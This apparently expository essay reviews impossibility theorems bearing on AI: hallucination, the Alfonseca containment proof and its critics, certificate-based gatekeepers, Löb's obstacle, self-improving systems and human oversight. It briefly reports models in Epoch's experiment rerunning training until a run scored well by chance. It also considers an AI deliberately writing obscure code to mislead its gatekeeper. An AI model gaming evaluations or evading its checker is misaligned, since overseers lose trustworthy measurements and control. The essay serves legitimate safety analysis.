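The paper attracted little notice until Wired featured it in early 2026. Landymore then covered it for the website Futurism in *AI Agents Are Mathematically Incapable of Doing Functional Work, Paper Finds*. That headline is hard to reconcile with METR's estimate in November that the best model could complete about half of the software tasks that take experts a working week. The Sikkas had argued that exhaustively verifying large software designs is intractable, because the number of states to check grows exponentially. They called this case "especially pertinent" because writing and verifying software is one of the main uses of language models. Fifteen months later, Claude had written safety proofs for 123 libraries, and Rocq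 checked them without going through the states one by one. The Sikkas had acknowledged that several models together, or a model combined with more rigorous tools, could do more than one model alone.

### An impossibility result without Gödel

Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, describes a model's answer as an auction in which internal components, each with some knowledge, bid to influence the next word. When they compete over a fact they share, no way of combining the bids can meet four conditions at once: report their knowledge truthfully, add no confidence beyond what they supply, keep every relevant component involved, and give the best available answer.

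A model can break one of these conditions without producing a falsehood. In a worked example, a tiny model correctly continues "The quick brown" with "fox" but still fails Karpowicz's test for added confidence. The size of that failure depends on how one divides the model into components, even though its output stays the same. Karpowicz compares the theorems with Gödel's only as a "historical analogy for orientation" and denies that they have the same scope.

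### Measured errors and human checkers

Garrido-Merchán and Puente tested 250 facts produced by two 2025 models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4.1, and found 248 of them correct, or 99.2 per cent. Given the sample size, they calculate that the true rate could be as low as 91 per cent. The models also chose which facts to state, which may be easier than answering whatever a user asks. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) reports that giving models relevant documents has made them more accurate, but not perfect.

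The diagonal theorem supports the conclusion that no model is right about everything. It can't explain why some models make fewer errors than others, because it applies equally to a model that is wrong half the time and to one that is wrong once in a billion answers. An argument for a human checker would also have to show that people catch the errors, which they often miss.

freeCodeCamp's *That's Embarrassing* cites a public database of cases in which a judge recorded receiving false or inaccurate AI-generated material. It held 1,633 cases in late June 2026, up from around 700 in January. These are counts of incidents, not an error rate, and wider use of AI may explain much of the increase. But in each case the material reached the court despite any checks by the person who submitted it. Expertise in AI is no safeguard either. Axios reports that Benj Edwards, a journalist who covers AI,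 lost a job over invented quotations in a story about a rogue AI agent. *The Future of Truth*, a book about AI's effect on reality, also contained made-up or misattributed quotations. Checking can use up the hours that the tools save, which tempts busy people to skip it.

Karpowicz considers a system that shows users the source documents before a model summarises them, and concludes that the problem is "not resolved, but relocated to our judgment". Readers may lack the expertise to understand the sources or accept a summary because it is persuasive.

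A checker can still be worth having. If a model gets one answer in 100 wrong and a checker catches nine in ten of those errors, users get one wrong answer in every 1,000. The checker could be a lawyer, a second model or a program that looks up every cited case, and the choice depends on how many errors each one misses and how much it costs.

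## Superintelligence: the proofs that safety cannot be decided by an algorithm

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that is, in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's words, "smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". People who worry about such a system want a guarantee that it is safe, not just a low error rate, because a single failure could be a catastrophe. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) argued that no algorithm can guarantee that a superintelligence will do no harm. Alfonseca and colleagues (2021) published a revised version in a journal, and newspapers and websites reported a mathematical proof that superintelligence cannot be controlled.

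### A program that does harm if another program halts

Alfonseca and colleagues divide containment into two tasks. A function Harm(R, D) determines whether program R will harm people when its input is D, the state of the world. A second function, Control(R, D), lets R run only if Harm answers no. To show that no algorithm can compute Harm, they use this program:

```
HaltHarm(T, I):
    run program T on input I
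    harm humans
```

T runs in isolation and can't hurt anyone by itself, so HaltHarm harms people exactly when T halts on I. A correct Harm function would therefore solve the halting problem. No algorithm can do that, so no algorithm computes Harm for every program and input. The proof of Rice's theorem uses the same construction.

The argument then moves from programs in general to superintelligence:

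1. No algorithm decides, for every program and input, whether running the program will harm people.
2. A superintelligence must be able to simulate any program, and the world can present it with any input.
3. It can also perform at least one action that harms people.
4. So no algorithm can decide whether a superintelligence will do harm, and containment is "incomputable".

The first step is a theorem, but the fourth doesn't follow from the first three. A machine can simulate any program and still be easy to judge if nothing in the simulation can trigger the harmful action. HaltHarm is hard to judge because its last line runs only after T finishes. The second and third steps give a superintelligence the ability to simulate any program and the ability to cause harm, but they don't make the harm depend on whether the simulated program finishes.

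Alfonseca and colleagues also write that any solution must simulate R in isolation to see what it would do, but simulation is only one method. For example, the proof that 2x + y falls on every pass of a loop covers every run of that loop without simulating any.

### What the authors and the press concluded

In their 2016 abstract, Alfonseca and colleagues call containment impossible in principle. In the 2021 abstract they say this only of "total containment", and in the journal version they add that programmers make progress on other incomputable problems by accepting approximate solutions. They conclude that in the best case we would have to live with "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". They also observe that people use smartphones every day without any proof that opening an app won't start a nuclear war. They doubt that we can rely on the same practical confidence with a superintelligence,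 but accept that computability theory cannot settle this.

The publicity was less careful. The Max Planck Society's press release of 11 January 2021, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, announced that control would be "fundamentally impossible". The theorem concerns what a single algorithm can do for all programs, but the "we" in the headline covers every method people might use. In the release, Iyad Rahwan, a co-author, explains that if a containment algorithm went quiet, nobody would know whether it was still analysing the threat or had stopped the harmful AI. This could happen if the algorithm had no time limit, but an engineer can set one and keep the AI switched off if the analysis hasn't finished by then. Synced (2021) reported that Alfonseca expected full control of even human-level AI to be impossible.

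Alfonseca and colleagues also used Rice's theorem to claim that "we may not even know when superintelligent machines have arrived", since no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program is intelligent. But we judge people's abilities by giving them tasks, without a method that works for every possible person. METR and other evaluators measure AI systems the same way.

To convey how hard containment would be, the paper compares it with the busy beaver problem. It notes that the five-state case was still open, with about 40 machines unresolved, and suggests that judging a superintelligence would be harder still. Volunteers settled the five-state case three years later. A superintelligence could well be harder to judge than a five-state machine, but size alone doesn't make it so, because engineers can design an AI with the aim of making it understandable, which nobody did for those machines.

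### Judging one program instead of all of them

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge replied in February 2021 with *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, which accepts the theorem but points out that nobody needs to judge arbitrary programs. For example, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is perfectly predictable. Similarly, we have a proof of Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure proves or refutes every mathematical statement.

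This doesn't fully answer the argument, because HaltHarm is a single program, and no algorithm decides which inputs make it do harm. Choosing one program to study doesn't help if it will run any program it is given. CSER replies that engineers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs, since the problems we want solved aren't arbitrary. It adds that a person with pencil and paper can also simulate any program, as Turing noted in a passage Alfonseca and colleagues quote, but we hardly call people unpredictable in principle. If the ability to simulate any program made an agent impossible to contain, people would be impossible to contain too.

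Alfonseca and colleagues had already rejected restricted programs. They wrote that formal verification works only for "highly restricted classes of programs and inputs", such as those for train scheduling, and that a machine meant to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change can't be limited in this way. The first claim was already doubtful in 2021, twelve years after the seL4 proof, and the 2026 proofs for ordinary software libraries contradict it. The second is harder to assess. Nobody has proved that a large language model is harmless, and such a proof would need a formal definition of harm, which doesn't exist.

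A better objection to CSER is that engineers don't write today's AI systems line by line. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who says that if we had to control a highly intelligent machine handed to us as a black box, "we would be toast". Russell's point is that we build the machines ourselves and can choose what goes into them. Fox replies that deep learning produces systems so opaque that they might as well have come from outer space. CSER also warned that AI systems may be unpredictable in practice, and called this a great potential source of risk. But this opacity comes from how developers train neural networks. It would remain even if the halting problem were solvable, and better interpretability methods could reduce it without contradicting any theorem.

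### Whether intelligence and morality are semantic properties

Fox attacks the use of Rice's theorem more directly. The theorem covers only semantic properties, which are determined entirely by the function a program computes. Fox argues that intelligence isn't a semantic property, because it also depends on speed. If ChatGPT had given exactly the same answers but taken a year over each, we would think it less intelligent, although it would have computed the same function. Morality may also depend on speed. A self-driving bus that has less than a second to choose between a cliff, a cyclist and an oncoming car isn't acting morally if it deliberates until it goes over the cliff.

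Fox therefore conjectures that intelligence, morality and superintelligence all require a program to finish within some time limit. A property with this requirement is not semantic unless no program has it, because we can add useless loops to any program that meets the limit until it runs too long, and it will still compute the same function. So Rice's theorem does not show that these properties are undecidable.

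Properties that aren't semantic can still be undecidable, as Fox acknowledges. Take the property "never does harm, and has an even number of characters in its text". It isn't semantic, because adding a space to a harmless program changes whether it has the property but not what it does. But a checker for it would also tell us whether any program is harmless, since we could first add a space to each program of odd length. Time limits can't generally be checked either. A fixed limit of five steps is easy to check, but a useful limit has to grow with the length of the input. Asperti (2008), in *The intensional content of Rice's theorem*, proved that no algorithm decides whether a program runs in polynomial time, that is, whether its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. The property is not even semi-decidable. Baldan and Ranzato (2021), in *A Rice’s Theorem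 for Abstract Semantics*, extended Rice's theorem to a class of properties that includes such growth rates.

Containment is the property that matters most for safety, and Fox concedes that it is semantic as Alfonseca and colleagues define it. Fox would add a condition that the machine must not expose dangerous information in its memory while it works, which would make the property non-semantic. But the original question of whether the machine's actions will harm people is still undecidable over all programs. Fox corrects the claim about recognising intelligence but leaves the main theorem unchanged.

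### Building from parts already proved safe

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) accepts that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned, meaning that it does what its makers intend. It proposes that developers instead build AIs from a finite set of components that they have proved safe, combining them only in ways that they have proved to preserve safety. This method can produce an unlimited number of systems, each with a proof of safety.

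They also want every system to halt. A standard neural network always does, because it does a fixed amount of computation for each output. Suppose we also have a "judge", a program that always halts and says whether a given output is acceptable for a given input. If inputs are L bits long, we could test the network on all 2^L of them, so its alignment is decidable. But 125-character prompts, at 8 bits per character, would require about 10^301 tests.

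Melo and colleagues suggest a less demanding method, which runs the judge on each output as the network produces it. If the judge rejects an output, the system returns a harmless default instead. Nobody has to predict what the network would do on every input, because the judge only assesses outputs that actually occur.

The guarantee can fail when developers run the network in a loop to make an agent. A judge designed for single outputs may never assess the whole sequence of actions, and the loop may never end. Melo and colleagues would add a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a set number of steps. Another option is to give the agent a goal in which the penalty for continuing eventually exceeds any possible reward.

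Melo and colleagues claim that guaranteed halting also makes a system's other properties decidable. This is true only if the inputs are also limited, since Rice's theorem can hold even for programs that always halt. They acknowledge that a decidable question may still take too long to answer, and that a system that always halts may still be misaligned. The hardest part in practice is writing the judge, since somebody has to define acceptable behaviour.

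### What finite evidence can establish

In November 2026 a new theorem gave a more detailed picture of what a checker can and can't do. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, considers an AI assistant that writes programs and a gatekeeper that decides from the code whether each may run. The gatekeeper has one rulebook for permitted programs and another for forbidden ones. Every verdict needs a certificate, a piece of finite evidence that a machine can check. There are three possible rules:

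- Safety: the program never performs a certain forbidden action, such as opening a safe.
- Confidentiality: the program publishes the same report whichever of two secret memos it receives.
- Response: the program eventually answers every request.

Pérez-Acle proves that no pair of rulebooks covers all the permitted programs and all the forbidden ones for any of these rules. The failure takes different forms:

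| Rule | Can certificates cover every violation? | Can certificates cover every compliant program? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Yes | No |
| Confidentiality | No | No |
| Response | No | No |
| Any of the three, judged only on the first T steps | Yes | Yes |

For safety, the certificate of a violation is the number of steps after which the program opens the safe, and anyone can check it by running the program for that long. So finite evidence can establish that a program is unsafe, but it can't establish in every case that a safe program is safe, because a program that has behaved well for a million steps may open the safe on the next. Many safe programs do have certificates of safety, for example those that contain no instruction for opening the safe.

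Confidentiality is harder because a program can leak information by publishing nothing. Suppose the program publishes a line when it receives the first memo and has so far published nothing for the second. If the line never comes, readers can tell which memo the program received. If the line is only late, there is no leak under this rule, which ignores timing. No amount of waiting distinguishes the two cases. With the response rule, an answer to one customer is no evidence about the next, and an unanswered customer may still get an answer tomorrow.

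All three cases follow from a general result. Certificates can cover a whole category of programs only if, for each program in it, some finite record of visible behaviour proves that the program belongs, whatever it does afterwards. A useful principle for people who write rules is therefore to require something that a program visibly does. For example, a finite record can establish that a program "publishes a signed statement before acting", but not that it "never acts improperly".

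### Programs of bounded size

With a time limit of T steps, the gatekeeper can answer every question in the table by running the program. Pérez-Acle proves that no checker that is always right can be much faster in the worst case. The proof uses a variant of program D from the halting proof, which any checker gets wrong if it answers well before the limit. Analysing code without running it can be faster, but only if the analyser sometimes abstains or makes mistakes.

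Limiting programs to m bits of memory also makes their safety decidable, but an infallible checker needs on the order of 2^m steps for some of them. Such a checker needs slightly more than m bits of memory, minus a constant that depends on the checker, so it can't use much less memory than the programs it checks.

These are worst cases, and Pérez-Acle also measured how often they arise. Among 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions, 1.6 per cent were unsafe. An eight-step test missed 30 per cent of the longest unsafe programs, but a 128-step test missed none of any length. There are 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions, and methods that never give a wrong verdict certified 98.2 per cent of them as safe or unsafe. Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstruction is "adversarial rather than typical".

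That conclusion matters more for superintelligence than for ordinary software. Vardi observed that programmers almost never write programs that stop for deep reasons. An AI that wanted to mislead its gatekeeper might write such programs on purpose, so a good record on human or random code would be weak evidence of how the gatekeeper would handle the AI's code.

But a gatekeeper can work without classifying every program, provided it has a checkable list that includes everything it must admit and nothing forbidden. The Linux kernel already applies this principle to small extension programs, called eBPF programs, and rejects any that its verifier can't prove safe. Under this policy, deliberately obscuring a program only gets it rejected. The policy also improves on the "positive error rate" that Alfonseca and colleagues thought unavoidable. If the definition of harm and the model of the machine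 are right, the gatekeeper never admits a harmful program and errs only by refusing safe ones.

### Restricting actions instead of judging programs

A gatekeeper can also leave a program's code alone and control what the program can do. McCann argued for this in *The Two Boundaries* (April 2026). McCann works for Mashin, which has a commercial interest in the approach. Under the proposal, a program may compute anything but can't act on the world directly. To send an email or change a database, it must submit a structured request, and a single checkpoint looks up whether the component making the request has permission.

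The check is decidable because it concerns the request and not the program that made it. Checking whether a request carries the required permission takes only a table lookup, whereas whether a program will ever break the policy is a semantic question, to which Rice's theorem applies. McCann reports a proof in Rocq that every action passes through the checkpoint. Operating systems have long worked in a similar way, since ordinary programs must send the system a request to open a file.

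Requiring permission only for actions answers the objection that restricted programs would be too weak to help with epidemics or climate change, because the computation stays as powerful as before. CSER had suggested that an AI shouldn't run arbitrary programs, which would give up more computational power.

McCann goes further and argues that Rice's theorem means methods that judge behaviour, such as filters on a model's output, must fail. But the theorem doesn't cover such filters, because it is about programs and they check individual outputs. McCann accepts this, but also objects that nobody can specify "harmful" precisely for ordinary language. That serious difficulty affects the checkpoint too. It can establish that an assistant has permission to send email, but not that a particular email will be harmless. McCann acknowledges that a system will enforce a bad policy as written, and that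 getting the policy right "requires human judgment".

### What follows for a human gatekeeper

Some readers have taken these proofs as a reason to put people in charge of checking. Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* presents the theorem of Alfonseca and colleagues as one of five reasons complete containment is impossible. It recommends risk management, including systems in which "human oversight plays a critical role". Human oversight may well reduce risk, but the theorem gives no reason to prefer it to oversight by software.

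In one of Pérez-Acle's examples, a program searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture and opens the safe if it finds one, so the program is safe exactly when the conjecture is true. No software can certify it today, and neither can a human expert who understands the code completely. A sensible person would refuse to run it, and a program that rejects whatever it can't prove safe would also block it.

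People seem to have an advantage here because we hold them to a different standard. The theorems are about a checker that must answer correctly for every program, whereas we let a human reviewer say "I'm not sure, so no". Software that may refuse in the same way is a sound analyser, and the theorems don't rule it out. The proofs give no reason to think that people can reliably judge programs that software can't, and people are poorly equipped to read as much code as an AI can write.

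Refusing programs to keep out unsafe ones can also exclude many safe ones. Pérez-Acle tested the crudest possible list, which admits a program only if the forbidden action appears nowhere in it, on tiny programs with a fixed number of states. The list never admitted an unsafe program, but it admitted only 72 per cent of the safe programs with three states and 47 per cent of those with five. Better analysis would admit some of the safe programs that this list refused. How many safe programs to give up to keep out a dangerous one depends on how much damage the dangerous one could do and who would suffer it.

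## Self-certification: whether a trusted machine needs an outside judge

Unlike the theorems covered so far, a recent one appears to give people an ability that machines lack. In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) consider an AI system that never gives a wrong answer and a group of people who trust it never to do so. They prove that those people can solve some problem that the system can't. Rina Panigrahy (Google Research) and Vatsal Sharan (University of Southern California) published the result in 2026 at FORC, a conference on responsible computing.

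The system in the theorem takes a question and either answers it or abstains. Three definitions matter:

- Accurate: the system never gives a wrong answer, though it may abstain.
- Trusted: everyone in some group assumes that the system is accurate.
- Human-level: whenever a human can prove the answer to a question, the system has some chance of giving that answer.

The theorem is that no system has all three properties. The third definition is strict, since a single question is enough to fail it. A careful mathematician who never guesses would fail it too, because other mathematicians can prove things that she can't.

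### The Gödel program

Call the system A. It examines a program and answers "well-behaved" (the program stops on every input), "not well-behaved" or "don't know". Suppose for now that A always stops and always gives the same verdict on the same program. Panigrahy and Sharan's program is short:

```
Gödel_program:
    if A(Gödel_program) = "well-behaved" then loop forever
    otherwise return 0
```

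A has three possible answers:

1. If A answers "well-behaved", the program loops forever, so A is wrong.
2. If A answers "not well-behaved", the program goes to its second line and stops, so A is wrong again.
3. If A answers "don't know", the program also goes to its second line and stops. A has made no error, but it has missed the fact that the program is well-behaved.

An accurate A must therefore abstain. Anyone who assumes A is accurate can rule out the first two cases and conclude that the program stops.

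In this simple version nobody needs to trust A, because the program takes no input and anyone can run it and watch it stop. Trust matters in the full proof, which also covers systems that may run forever or answer at random. There the program takes two inputs, a program P and a trace T, which is a record of every step of a run of A. It works as follows:

1. If T is not a genuine record of A examining P, return 0.
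2. If T is genuine and ends with the verdict "well-behaved", run P on the pair (P, T) and return "Not" followed by P's output.
3. Otherwise return 0.

Checking a trace takes finite time, so the program can run forever only while it is running P. But it runs P only if A has called P well-behaved, and if A is accurate, P stops. Someone who trusts A can therefore prove that the program stops on every input, which nobody could establish by running it, because there are infinitely many inputs. An accurate A can never reach the same verdict. If it did, the program could be given its own text and the trace of that run, and it would have to return "Not" followed by its own output, which is impossible.

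### Planning, networks and calibrated systems

Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to planning. Any running program can be turned into a puzzle in which the positions are the program's states, the moves are its steps and the goal is to halt. For every accurate, trusted system, there is a puzzle on which it answers "don't know", even though a short proof shows that no sequence of moves reaches the goal.

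They also consider whether a route leads from one point to another in a finite network. For any size T, there is a network on which A must answer "don't know" unless it runs for nearly T steps, although people who trust A can prove in a few lines that no route exists. With more time, A could explore the whole network and find the answer, so this limit concerns speed and doesn't depend on undecidability.

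A further version allows for some error. Panigrahy and Sharan call A calibrated if, whenever it has any chance of answering "halts", that chance is within 0.25 of the program's actual chance of halting, and likewise for "does not halt". If a calibrated system always stops, there is a program that provably halts with probability at least 0.99, but on which the system always abstains.

### Where the outsiders' advantage comes from

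The people in the theorem have one advantage over A, which is that they are allowed to assume A is accurate. A second machine given that assumption as an axiom can write the same proof. A might even be able to prove that if A is accurate, the program stops, but it can't drop the condition and answer that the program stops.

The proof also works when the trusted party is human. Suppose a committee of experts certifies programs by a written procedure precise enough for a computer to simulate. Someone could write a program that simulates the committee's verdict on the program itself, loops forever if the verdict is "well-behaved" and otherwise stops. The committee must abstain or be wrong, and a machine that trusts the committee can prove that the program stops. If nobody can simulate the experts, the program could send them its text, wait for their verdict and do the opposite. Whiteley made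 much the same point against Lucas with a sentence that everyone except Lucas could consistently assert.

Panigrahy and Sharan say that, unlike Lucas and Penrose, they are not trying to show "a separation between any AI system and human reasoning", nor arguing for the "strict superiority of human reasoning over AI". Their claim covers only systems that are accurate and trusted. Their theorem holds where Lucas's argument fails because Lucas had to know that the machine was consistent, whereas they state the equivalent assumption openly and call it trust. But their conclusion is reliable only if that trust is warranted. If A is inaccurate and calls the short program well-behaved, the people who trust A will "prove" that the program stops when it actually runs forever.

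Developers could train a new system, A′, to handle the program that defeats A, but another program would then defeat A′. Panigrahy and Sharan accept that an accurate, trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They suggest, more speculatively, that questions about a system's own verdicts may come up once systems have general-purpose abilities. Such questions are likely to come up in self-improvement, because an AI system would have to judge another system very much like itself.

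### Löb's theorem

An AI system could be designed to take an action only after proving, in some formal system T, that the action is safe. To replace itself with a faster successor that follows the same rule, it would need a general principle that if T proves an action is safe, then the action is safe, because it can't predict every decision the successor will make. This principle looks harmless, since the system already relies on T for its own actions.

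In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved a theorem that makes the principle unusable. If T proves "if T proves S, then S is true", then T already proves S. The proof uses Gödel's second incompleteness theorem:

1. Suppose that T proves "if T proves S, then S is true".
2. Add "S is false" to T as an extra axiom, and call the result U. U proves that T does not prove S, since otherwise S would be true.
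3. If T does not prove S, then U is consistent. This is because a contradiction in U would show that S can't be false, which would amount to a proof of S in T.
4. U can carry out the reasoning in step 3, so U proves its own consistency.
5. By Gödel's theorem, only an inconsistent system can do that. So U contains a contradiction, and T therefore proves S.

Let S be the statement that some dangerous action is safe. If T contained the general principle, T would prove S, and it would prove the same about every other action, so a system that trusted all its own proofs could approve anything.

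Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this problem the Löbian obstacle in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013). A tiling agent approves the construction of very similar agents, which then do the same. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) showed that an agent reasoning in ordinary set theory can't use this argument to justify even an obviously safe rewrite. Giving the agent the general principle causes a different failure. Suppose it wants a button pressed and doesn't care when. It reasons that if it waits, its future self will either press the button or find a proof that the button will get pressed later, and it trusts such proofs. So it waits, its future self reasons the same way, and the button never gets pressed.

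Fallenstein and Soares describe two partial solutions. In the first, an agent starts with a theory T7 that lets it trust proofs in a weaker theory T6, which lets it trust proofs in T5, and so on down to T0, which is ordinary set theory. The agent can then rewrite itself only seven times. The second, better solution uses an endless sequence of theories. Each lets the agent trust proofs in the next, but only for a limited class of statements, such as the statement that at every future time the AI will not yet have destroyed the world. An agent using these theories can justify any number of rewrites. They still considered a fully satisfying solution an open problem.

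Löb's theorem also doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities instead of proofs, as Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches proofs that certain agents of this kind have no reason to modify themselves. The paper calls its first results "not very satisfying", partly because one of them assumes the agent already believes its own decisions are good. It also treats a human's decision about whether to trust an AI as an instance of the same problem.

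### The Gödel machine

The best-known design for a machine that approves its own improvements by proof predates this work. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) set out to eliminate "the restrictive need for human effort" in inventing better problem-solving programs. A Gödel machine starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, what is known about its surroundings and how to measure its success. One part of its program works on the task while another searches for a rewrite of the program, together with a proof that making the change now would bring more success than continuing to search. When the machine finds both, it makes the change, which may replace the search procedure itself. Because the proof must account for everything the machine might find by searching longer, Schmidhuber could show that each change is the best available, relative to the axioms.

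The machine must ignore any improvement that it can't prove to be one. Schmidhuber was not troubled by this, because if no proof exists, "then humans cannot do much either". This form of the symmetry objection is right about proofs, but people have always improved programs without them, by trying a change and measuring the result. A machine that requires proof can't use this method, which is available to people and to other machines.

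Fallenstein and Soares argue that the Gödel machine also faces the Löbian obstacle, because it can't prove the consistency of a successor that uses the same theory. It could switch only to successors with weaker theories. Nobody has built a full Gödel machine.

### Artemov's consistency proof

Sergei Artemov, a logician at the City University of New York, argues that a formal system can certify its own consistency. His November survey, *Provability of Consistency* (2026), builds on a proof he gave in *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* (2024). He accepts Gödel's theorem but disputes what people have concluded from it.

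Logicians usually express the consistency of Peano arithmetic in a single sentence: for every x, x does not encode a derivation of 0 = 1. Gödel showed that Peano arithmetic can't prove this sentence if it is consistent. Artemov instead represents consistency as an endless series of statements: 0 does not encode such a derivation, 1 does not, 2 does not, and so on. He describes a procedure, called a selector, that takes any number n and writes a proof of the nth statement. He then gives one finite proof, within Peano arithmetic, that the selector always succeeds. If n encodes a derivation, the selector works like this:

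1. Measure how complex the formulae in the derivation are.
2. Write a definition of truth for formulae up to that complexity. Peano arithmetic can't define truth for all its formulae at once, but it can for each level of complexity.
3. Show that every axiom in the derivation is true by this definition and that every step preserves truth.
4. Conclude that the derivation does not end in 0 = 1, which is false.

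Grobner (2026), in *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem*, extended the method to standard set theory.

Critics doubt that this amounts to proving consistency. In a 2019 mailing-list exchange, *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"*, the philosopher Riki Heck considered a similar claim, that for every n a theory proves that n does not encode a derivation of 0 = 1. Heck showed that a weak theory of arithmetic can prove this claim even about inconsistent theories. If n does not encode such a derivation, the theory can prove this by calculation, and if n does encode one, the theory is inconsistent and so proves everything, including that n does not. Artemov replied that he had proposed a different notion, and Heck answered that Artemov's proof was only an informal version of the same thing.

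The 2026 paper describes a selector that uses this trick. Artemov excludes it because it isn't based on a genuine informal proof of consistency, so you can't tell a good selector from a bad one from the formal proof alone. He points out that the usual approach needs a similar judgement, since somebody has to decide that Gödel's sentence expresses consistency.

A written response to *Representing and proving the consistency of PA in PA*, a talk that Artemov gave in Moscow in September 2025, raises another objection. The selector shows that Peano arithmetic proves each statement in the series. To conclude that all the statements are true, we also have to assume that whatever Peano arithmetic proves is true. Peano arithmetic can justify this assumption for any particular statement in the series, but not for all of them at once.

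Artemov writes that his findings "dismantle the Lucas-Penrose argument" and remove a supposed barrier to AI that verifies itself. That argument had already failed for other reasons. The Löbian obstacle remains, because selector proofs add no new theorems to Peano arithmetic and so don't supply the general principle that an agent would need to trust its successor. Selector proofs in Peano arithmetic also can't establish the consistency of the stronger system formed by adding Gödel's sentence as an axiom, as *Properties of Selector Proofs* (2025) notes.

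Even an undisputed proof of this kind would do little to reassure someone who doubted the system, because an inconsistent system proves everything, including its own consistency. Artemov accepts this and relies on the informal proof for assurance, so a reader still has to judge that proof from outside the system.

### Successors accepted on tests

Researchers who build self-improving systems have mostly given up on proof. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) calls Schmidhuber's requirement of proof impractical and uses experiments instead. The system edits the code of a coding agent, tests each new version on programming tasks and keeps an archive of versions as starting points for further changes. Its score on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, rose from 20 to 50 per cent. The system could not change the procedure that managed the archive. *Hyperagents* (2026) describes a successor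 that can also rewrite the procedure for proposing changes. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models*, a theoretical paper from July 2026, also avoids exact self-verification. Its design requires only approximate trust in a successor over a limited period.

AI systems also help build the next generation of commercial models, mainly by writing code, and developers use tests to decide whether a new model is good enough. AI's contribution to the research was still uneven in late 2026. In Epoch AI's October test, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved only 15 per cent of the gain from a human invention. But METR's November ratings showed that models had clearly improved within a year at designing evaluations of AI, and so at writing the tests that their successors will have to pass.

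Epoch's experiment also shows a weakness of tests, since both models improved their scores by repeating training runs until one scored well by chance. An outside judge was clearly useful here because any researcher, human or machine, who chooses which results to report can make a method look better than it is. This reason for using an outside judge has nothing to do with Gödel's or Löb's theorems.

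### Which outside checks the theorems support

The theorems do support one kind of outside check, a stronger set of axioms. Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, but set theory can prove it. The same approach works for software. Two of the programs that checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis come with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they can't accept a false proof. A machine can use the stronger axioms as well as a person can. Somebody has to accept the strongest axioms without proof, but no theorem gives people better grounds for doing so than machines have.

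Löb's theorem prevents a system from approving all its successor's proofs in advance, but it still allows the simpler arrangement of checking them one at a time. If the successor submits a proof that a particular action is safe, the older system can check the proof and reach the same conclusion. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026), which studies the limits on verifying a proposed self-modification, calls the Gödel machine's version of this idea a "proof-carrying gate". The checker can be far simpler than the system it checks. For example, Rocq could check all the safety proofs that Claude wrote for 123 libraries, though it could not have found them itself.

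This works only where somebody has defined safety precisely enough to prove it. Otherwise, the evidence comes from tests, and the judge's independence matters more than whether the judge is human. A copy of the model under test would probably share its mistakes, and a person who sees only the model's own report is not much more likely to find them.

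## Human oversight: the human modelled as an oracle

Developers often put a person "in the loop" to judge an AI system from outside and approve, correct or stop what it does. Some researchers describe that person as an oracle. In computability theory, an oracle doesn't have to supply anything a machine couldn't, although the word suggests that the person does.

### Turing's oracle and the outside operator

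Turing introduced oracles in 1939. An oracle machine is an ordinary program with one extra instruction, which lets it write a question on a special tape and have the answer replace the question in a single step. Turing's oracle answered questions that no algorithm can settle in general, and he wanted to know which problems would stay unsolvable even with such help. He insisted that the oracle was not a machine, but he wasn't describing a person either.

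Turing's 1936 paper mentions "choice machines", which pause at certain points until an outside operator makes an arbitrary choice. The operator doesn't need any special power of calculation, and the idea is closer to a person in the loop than an oracle is. *In folly ripe. In reason rotten. Putting machine theology to rest* (2017) connects choice machines with people who interact with a computation while it runs.

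In the modern definition, an oracle can be any function from questions to answers, including one a pocket calculator could compute. So calling a person an oracle doesn't show that the person can do anything a machine can't.

### Three kinds of human involvement

Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, use this broad definition. In their model, the machine decides when to ask a person and what to do with the answers, and the person supplies the answers, right or wrong. A question counts as a "real query" only if the answer can change which final outputs are possible. They distinguish three kinds of system, which they illustrate with a route planner:

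| Kind of involvement | What the person can do | Route planner |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | Let the machine continue or stop it | Accept or reject the only route offered |
| Endpoint action | Answer one real query, which determines the output | Choose from a list of routes |
| Involved interaction | Answer many real queries, with no limit fixed in advance | Say "I want to visit my sibling", then answer questions about dates, luggage and passengers |

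A machine that can keep asking a person questions can solve more problems than one that can ask the same person only a single question at the end. Chiodo and colleagues therefore favour involved interaction. The format also matters for practical reasons. The answers to twenty yes-or-no questions convey as much information as one choice from a list of 2^20 (about a million) options, but nobody would read a list that long.

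According to an appendix, the human's task "is precisely one which cannot be automated". The appendix gives a practical reason. If developers knew what the person would answer, or how the person would work it out, they could program that instead. This explains why designers involve people today, but it doesn't prove that they always will.

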